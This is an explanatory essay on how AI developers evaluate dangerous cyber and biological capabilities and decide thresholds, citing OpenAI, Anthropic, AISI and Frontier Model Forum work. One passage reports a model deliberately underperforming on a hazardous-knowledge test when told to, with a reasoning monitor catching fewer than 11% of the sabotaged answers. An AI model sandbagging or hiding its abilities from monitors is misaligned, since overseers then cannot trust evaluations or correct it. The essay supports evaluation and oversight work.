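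### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

A developer who wants to rule out a danger has to show that a model that fails the proxy task would also fail the real one. Generous starting conditions strengthen this argument, because a model that can't take over a network even with a stolen password almost certainly can't do it without one. But they make it harder to rule the danger in, which requires showing that success at the proxy would carry over to the real task. A model that succeeds with the password might fail without it.

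Bayes' rule shows how large the difference can be. Suppose evaluators initially see a 30% chance that a new model can carry out a particular attack. They can run a strict test, where the model starts from nothing on a small budget, or a generous one, where it gets a foothold and plenty of time. The pass rates in the first two rows are invented.

| | Strict test | Generous test |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate if the model is capable | 60% | 98% |
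| Pass rate if it is not | 5% | 40% |
| Chance that it is capable, after a pass | 84% | 51% |
| Chance that it is capable, after a failure | 15% | 1% |

The last figure in the generous column comes from

P(capable | failure) = (0.3 × 0.02) / (0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 1.4%

A model that fails the generous test almost certainly lacks the dangerous capability, but one that passes has only about even odds of having it. The strict test is much better at confirming a dangerous capability than at ruling one out.

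If a quarter of capable models would fail the generous test because they would attack in a way it doesn't allow, the chance that a failing model is capable rises from 1% to 16%. The generous test is then no better than the strict one at ruling out the danger.

The acceptable chance of danger depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would be 20 times as bad as putting safeguards on a harmless one, the developer should add them whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. In the example, a model that failed only the strict test would still need safeguards. A developer can therefore have good reason to act on a danger that it merely cannot rule out.

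### The conditions for an inability argument

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) state in *Declare and Justify* that a proxy test can rule out a danger only if any model capable of the dangerous task would also pass the test. Evaluators must also have considered every relevant threat and drawn out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, if the evaluators understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. But they see no clear way to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might take a route that no person would think of.

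Developers also test for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the gap between the two is wide enough for developers to run a test within it. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can predict how wide the gap will be, or whether there will be one. AISI's results on Zero Energy lend this objection some support, since GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network and its successor did so in every completed run.

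A fully written-out argument of this kind is called a safety case. AI researchers borrowed the practice from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI drafted one for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). In their example, a technical non-expert wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the model can't raise this person to the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice".

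To support the claim, evaluators choose two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. They measure how well non-experts and apprentices do with only internet search, as a baseline for the scores. Then they check that the model, or a person using it, stays below the apprentice's level. At each step, the developer also has to list "defeaters", or reasons the argument might fail.

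Under the template, evaluators can dismiss the scenario if the model fails either set of challenges, because the attack requires both skills. They can rule the danger in only if the model succeeds at every stage. However, this rule becomes less safe as evaluators add tests. If a capable model passes each of five tests 95% of the time, it will fail at least one 23% of the time. Evaluators may also have a commercial incentive to pick tasks that the model does badly, which Goemans and colleagues list among their defeaters.

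Developers save work by concentrating on the scenarios that demand the least skill, reasoning that a model that can't help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a hard one. But difficulty for people often doesn't match difficulty for models, which weakens this reasoning. On Irregular's real-system challenges, for example, Astra solved a larger share of the Hard group than of the Medium group.

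Evaluators should put as much effort into drawing out the model's ability as the attacker could. Ordinary prompts may be enough if the attacker is an amateur. If the attacker is a state, evaluators need the best available tools and must train the model further on relevant data, and even then the state may be able to train it on a private collection of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the threshold lower than seems necessary, to leave a margin for such advantages.

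In 2024 they thought it very unlikely that current models could underperform on purpose for strategic reasons. That part of the template is now outdated. In September 2026, OpenAI told Astra to do worse on a test of hazardous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert underperformance reliably. The experiment measured whether Astra can underperform covertly when told to, not whether it would do so without instruction. Still, the problem almost entirely affects arguments that rule a danger out, because a model can hide an ability much more easily than it can fake a working exploit.

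Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions, have outside experts review them, and stop development if the justification is inadequate. They believe that developers can't currently justify many of the assumptions, so the proposal would probably halt development of some models now. Goemans and colleagues accept that parts of their template could turn out to be false, but they expect even an imperfect written argument to improve decisions by exposing its weak points. Developers increasingly assume instead that the model is dangerous and add safeguards, so they need to prove that the safeguards work rather than that the model lacks dangerous capabilities.

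### Three kinds of assessment

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how members of this industry body make threshold decisions and distinguishes three kinds of assessment.

| Assessment | Method | What it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | Compare the model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model | The model is no more dangerous than one already judged acceptable | The benchmarks may miss the ability that changed |
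| Bottleneck | Test an ability that experts think attackers lack | A barrier would remain even if everyone had the model | The experts may have chosen the wrong barrier |
| Threat simulation | Have people or the model attempt a large part of the scenario | The model does not enable the scenario, or raises the risk by a measured amount | High cost, and a set-up that removes real obstacles |

In July 2026, Anthropic assessed the risk that Claude Opus 5 would act against its developers' intentions by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low risk of this kind. Anthropic argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and had no new worrying traits. Any mistake in the judgement about Fable 5 would carry over to the one about Opus 5.

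Starting conditions matter less in a relative assessment because both models get the same ones, but they can still affect the result. If evaluators give both models access to the target system at the start, and the new model has improved only at breaking in, the two will look equally dangerous.

Developers usually rule out a danger with bottleneck assessments. In biology, the Frontier Model Forum suggests expert performance as a natural dividing line. If a novice using the model still performs well below an expert on an essential task, the bottleneck probably remains. One weakness is that evaluators usually test models one at a time. An attacker can combine a model that is good at ideas with another that is good at carrying them out, and neither developer's test will reveal the combined ability. In the Hugging Face intrusion, weaker agents benefited in a similar way from using stronger agents'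 discoveries.

A threat simulation is the most direct evidence of the three because it doesn't depend on anyone having identified the right bottleneck. The Forum notes that trials with novices remove obstacles such as specifying the goal and getting into a laboratory or obtaining materials. Failure in these trials is therefore stronger evidence that novices would fail in a real attempt, while success is weaker evidence that they would succeed. A small trial can still be inconclusive under these easier conditions. Active Site gave its novices a stocked laboratory but had too few participants to rule out a doubling of the success rate.

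Time and money also affect the choice. According to the Forum, a relative assessment can take days, a bottleneck assessment can take from a few days to a couple of weeks, and full simulations may be too expensive to run for every model. Developers therefore have to base most release decisions on benchmarks and bottleneck tests, with an occasional simulation to check whether those tests are still predictive.

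### OpenAI's cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level in its safety policy. On 1 September, after further tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold, making it the first OpenAI model to receive that rating. By then OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections, so being unable to rule out "Critical" was enough to change what the company did.

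A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from a high-level goal alone. The table matches each part to the main evidence, including AISI's later results.

| Requirement | Main evidence | What remains open |
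|---|---|---|
| First: exploits for unknown flaws | Astra broke into a browser and an operating system through flaws it had found itself | Little |
| First: many hardened critical systems | The same two targets, and real products in Irregular's tests | Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets |
| First: no human intervention | Experts supervised but offered no ideas | Experts chose the targets and supplied the source code |
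| Second: only a high-level goal | AISI gave the models one objective in Zero Energy | The objective named a specific technical result |
| Second: novel strategy, hardened target | The models did original research in Zero Energy | Nobody was defending the network |
| Second: end to end | Irregular's long scenarios, and Zero Energy | Zero Energy runs began with access to the internal network |

OpenAI doesn't say which criterion Astra met, but its summary closely follows the first. OpenAI writes that "with the right tools and access" the model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

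The model had considerable tools and access, including the targets' source code. This is fair for an open-source browser, whose code anyone can download, but many critical systems run software whose code is secret. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 88% of the tasks in one attempt on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. Secret code would therefore probably slow the model without stopping it, although breaking into a program takes more than understanding it.

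The operating-system test also began partway through an attack. Astra started with an ordinary user's account and gained full control of the machine, so an outsider would first have needed a way to run programs there. The browser exploit could provide one, because it ran commands on the victim's computer when the browser opened a malicious file. OpenAI reported the two as separate results and withheld the product names, so it is unclear whether they would work together on one machine.

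The word "many" is the hardest to support. OpenAI writes that its experts supervised "several" long evaluations on real targets, and it describes two. Without the total, outsiders can't calculate how often Astra succeeds. Even if there were only two targets and Astra succeeded on both, its true success rate on similar software could be as low as 22% (at 95% confidence). Irregular's tests add breadth, although most of the Medium and Hard challenges remained unsolved.

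Astra clearly outperformed the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the benchmarks, but mostly on an easier task. It scored 39% against 5.5% on flaws that became public between June and August 2026, and 42.4% against 30.3% on ExploitGym. Both tests give the model information about a known flaw, so they measure exploitation, which is only half of what the first criterion requires.

The public evidence shows that Astra can defeat some hardened systems alone, and "many" is a plausible extrapolation. The rating still seems right as a decision about safeguards, because OpenAI didn't need certainty to justify stronger ones. But a mistaken rating would have done some harm, because OpenAI expected the new safeguards to interrupt legitimate work, including some by defenders, more often than it ultimately intends.

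OpenAI ran these tests without its production safeguards, which is the right starting condition for deciding whether the model needs them. The version available to most customers refuses to build exploits.

### What an assumed compromise adds

AISI published the Zero Energy results three months after the rating, so they can't have contributed to it. But they are relevant to the second criterion, for which OpenAI had offered less evidence.

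The criterion limits the instructions a model receives, and a position inside the network isn't an instruction, so the assumed compromise only slightly weakens the claim that the models worked from a goal alone. The wording of the objective matters more. AISI asked for control of the research systems through one administrator's password hash, which specified what would count as success. Had it asked the models to steal the company's research, they would have had to decide which systems to take over, though for models this capable, that decision was probably a small part of the difficulty.

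"End-to-end" is harder to interpret because OpenAI's criterion doesn't define where an attack begins. If an attack can start from a purchased foothold, Zero Energy comes close to a direct demonstration. If it must start from outside, Zero Energy tests only the stage after entry, with a success rate near 100% given a foothold, and almost all the remaining doubt is about gaining that foothold.

The router fault that put the models inside the network also affects how much their results show about an attack from outside. GPT-5.6 Sol failed even with access to the internal machines, so its failure is stronger evidence that it couldn't have taken over the network from outside. Astra's success is weaker evidence that it could have, because it had the same access.

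### Anthropic's biology decision

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns the production of known weapons, and CB-2 is higher. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote of Opus 5 that it would "treat the model as having" CB-1 capabilities, which leaves open whether the model had them. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judged that the model did have CB-1 capabilities and, with some uncertainty, that it fell short of CB-2.

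The latest decision concerns Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same model with different safeguards. Fable has strong protections against biological and cyber misuse and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. Anthropic again concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. It therefore ruled out the higher danger, which is a stronger claim than saying it couldn't confirm it.

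The evidence came partly from an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on scientific scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from Anthropic's report, and they are mixed.

Some of the results suggest a large benefit. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. At eight hours a day, 15 days is 120 hours, or 7.5 times the 16-hour limit. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within the limit without the model. However, these figures come from estimates and impressions, not from a comparison with people who worked without the model. A longer estimate might also reflect teams attempting more work rather than doing it better.

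Anthropic seems to have based its decision mainly on the quality of the reports. No report produced with this model or earlier ones has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited research that was only loosely relevant. It concluded that Mythos 5.2 is very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging novelty.

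This is a more convincing argument for ruling out a danger than a low score from the model alone. At least one of the teams consisted of experts, who could have corrected the model's judgement, and even the best reports still scored badly.

Sixteen hours is far less time than a serious group would take, and a plan that scores 3 after two days might score much higher after two months of revision. The teams also had operational trouble that Anthropic attributes partly to its products and tools, and a determined attacker might fix those problems. Both conditions lower the score, which could make the model look less dangerous than it is. The feasibility score also needs a human baseline. If experienced teams working without AI for months would also score 3, the scale is harsh and the result doesn't show that a barrier remains.

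Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He also doubts that the method would give warning of a sudden change, because the scores rise a little with each model and each small rise looks acceptable. Anthropic had given reference values for some earlier virology tests, such as fewer than 1.8 critical failures per protocol. Publishing a comparable figure for feasibility before the exercise would have made the decision much easier to check.

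### Whether the reports explain their conclusions

A critic had already raised Mowshowitz's question in 2025, complaining that developers reported scores and then declared their models safe without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion or what results would have changed it. OpenAI's o3, for instance, matched or beat experts on several biology tests, yet OpenAI placed it below its High threshold. The critic also thought that developers often failed to get the best performance from their models, and that outsiders couldn't tell how much this mattered.

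OpenAI addresses much of this complaint for biology in its 2026 report on Astra. It considers practical laboratory knowledge one of the main bottlenecks for novices, and it publishes an "indicative threshold" for each of the four tests it uses to measure that knowledge. Three are based on the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile. The fourth, for tacit knowledge, is the score that experts' most common answers would earn.

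| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Counting refusals as successes gives the highest score the model could have earned, which makes it the right method for ruling a danger out, but it would be wrong for ruling one in because it credits Astra with answers it never gave. The decision hardly depends on the method, however. Judging by the figures, Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions on the tacit-knowledge test correctly and declined 16. Excluding refusals, it scored 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is still above the threshold.

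Astra passed three tests and failed one. If a novice needed all four abilities to succeed, that failure would have been enough to rule out the danger. OpenAI instead treated Astra as High as a precaution. This was sensible, partly because the results were odd. Astra fell short of the experts on obvious errors in well-known procedures but beat them on subtler errors in private ones. The two thresholds were set by different groups of experts, one of 19 people and the other of 12, so the second threshold depends on how roughly the third-best of 12 people performed.

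OpenAI's wording is less careful than its table. In one place it writes that Astra "reaches" the High level in biology. Elsewhere it writes that it is treating the model as High as a precaution and that laboratory trials might change the conclusion. The second statement means that OpenAI has not ruled out the danger, but a reader who saw only the first would think the tests had confirmed it.

OpenAI did argue that Astra falls short of the Critical level in biology, which concerns experts and new threats. It used four prediction tasks, such as how well altered viral shells would package their contents, and Astra missed the threshold on all four. OpenAI also ran a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and in two of the tasks it supplied specialised biology models or their output, so those tests covered one obvious way to get better predictions. But it describes the thresholds as preliminary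 and bases them partly on a survey of 14 experts. It also assumes that someone who can't make these predictions can't design a dangerous pathogen, which it presents as a belief rather than a finding.

OpenAI explains less elsewhere in the same report. For cyberattacks, it gives no threshold for any benchmark and doesn't explain how many systems count as "many". For AI research, it reports that Astra fixed 78% of a set of bugs from its own experiments and that this is below the threshold for High, but it doesn't state the threshold in the accompanying text. So the 2025 criticism still applies in part. It matters more for AI research, where an unexplained conclusion led to less protection, than for the cyber rating, where it led to more.

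### What a report should disclose

Readers need to know the test conditions to judge either kind of argument. The table lists what a report should state and applies the list to OpenAI's browser test of Astra, which OpenAI describes in more detail than most.

| Item | What to state | The browser test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Where the model begins and which stages are already complete | A research environment containing the browser |
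| Credentials | Logins, keys and permissions supplied | None mentioned |
| Information | Code, documents, hints and internet access | Source code and web access, no expert ideas |
| Goal | The instruction, and how specific it is | Find unknown flaws and compromise the browser |
| Defenders | People and automatic systems that could respond | None mentioned |
| Human help | What people did during the run | Supervision and checking, then a request to adapt the exploit to the official release |
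| Budget | Time, money, tokens and number of copies | 41 hours in total and up to 64 copies, with no cost given |
| Scoring rule | What counts as success, how many attempts, how refusals count | A working exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox, with no number of attempts given |
| Untested stages | Parts of the attack that the test left out | Getting a victim to open the file, and everything after the break-in |

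The two most important gaps are the number of attempts and the cost. A reader who doesn't know how many attempts were made can't tell a reliable ability from a lucky run, and it is hard to say which attackers could afford to do the same without knowing the cost.

Evaluators need to be particularly careful with information because they can give it to the model by accident. In a protein-binding test that OpenAI has now retired, the model had to identify which of five candidates would bind, without being told how many would. Some versions of the model worked out that exactly one would, because the name of a software setting contained "single_true". Astra itself scored 0% on the test, while its predecessor had scored 7.6%. A drop like that also needs explaining, because the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to treat an unexpectedly low score as a possible sign of a faulty set-up or deliberate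 underperformance.

The scoring rule can change a result just as much. The 2025 critic pointed out that Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing several attempts. Neither figure is wrong, but a reader would draw very different conclusions from them.

Some details could help attackers. OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and the operating system because many copies may still be unpatched, and it keeps its full biological scenarios private. Barnett and Thiergart accept that developers should not publish anything that would alert attackers to new methods, and they want outside experts to review the assumptions and the reasons for them. Few of the items in the table are this sensitive. A developer can disclose the number of attempts, the budget and the untested stages without telling anyone how to repeat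 the attack.
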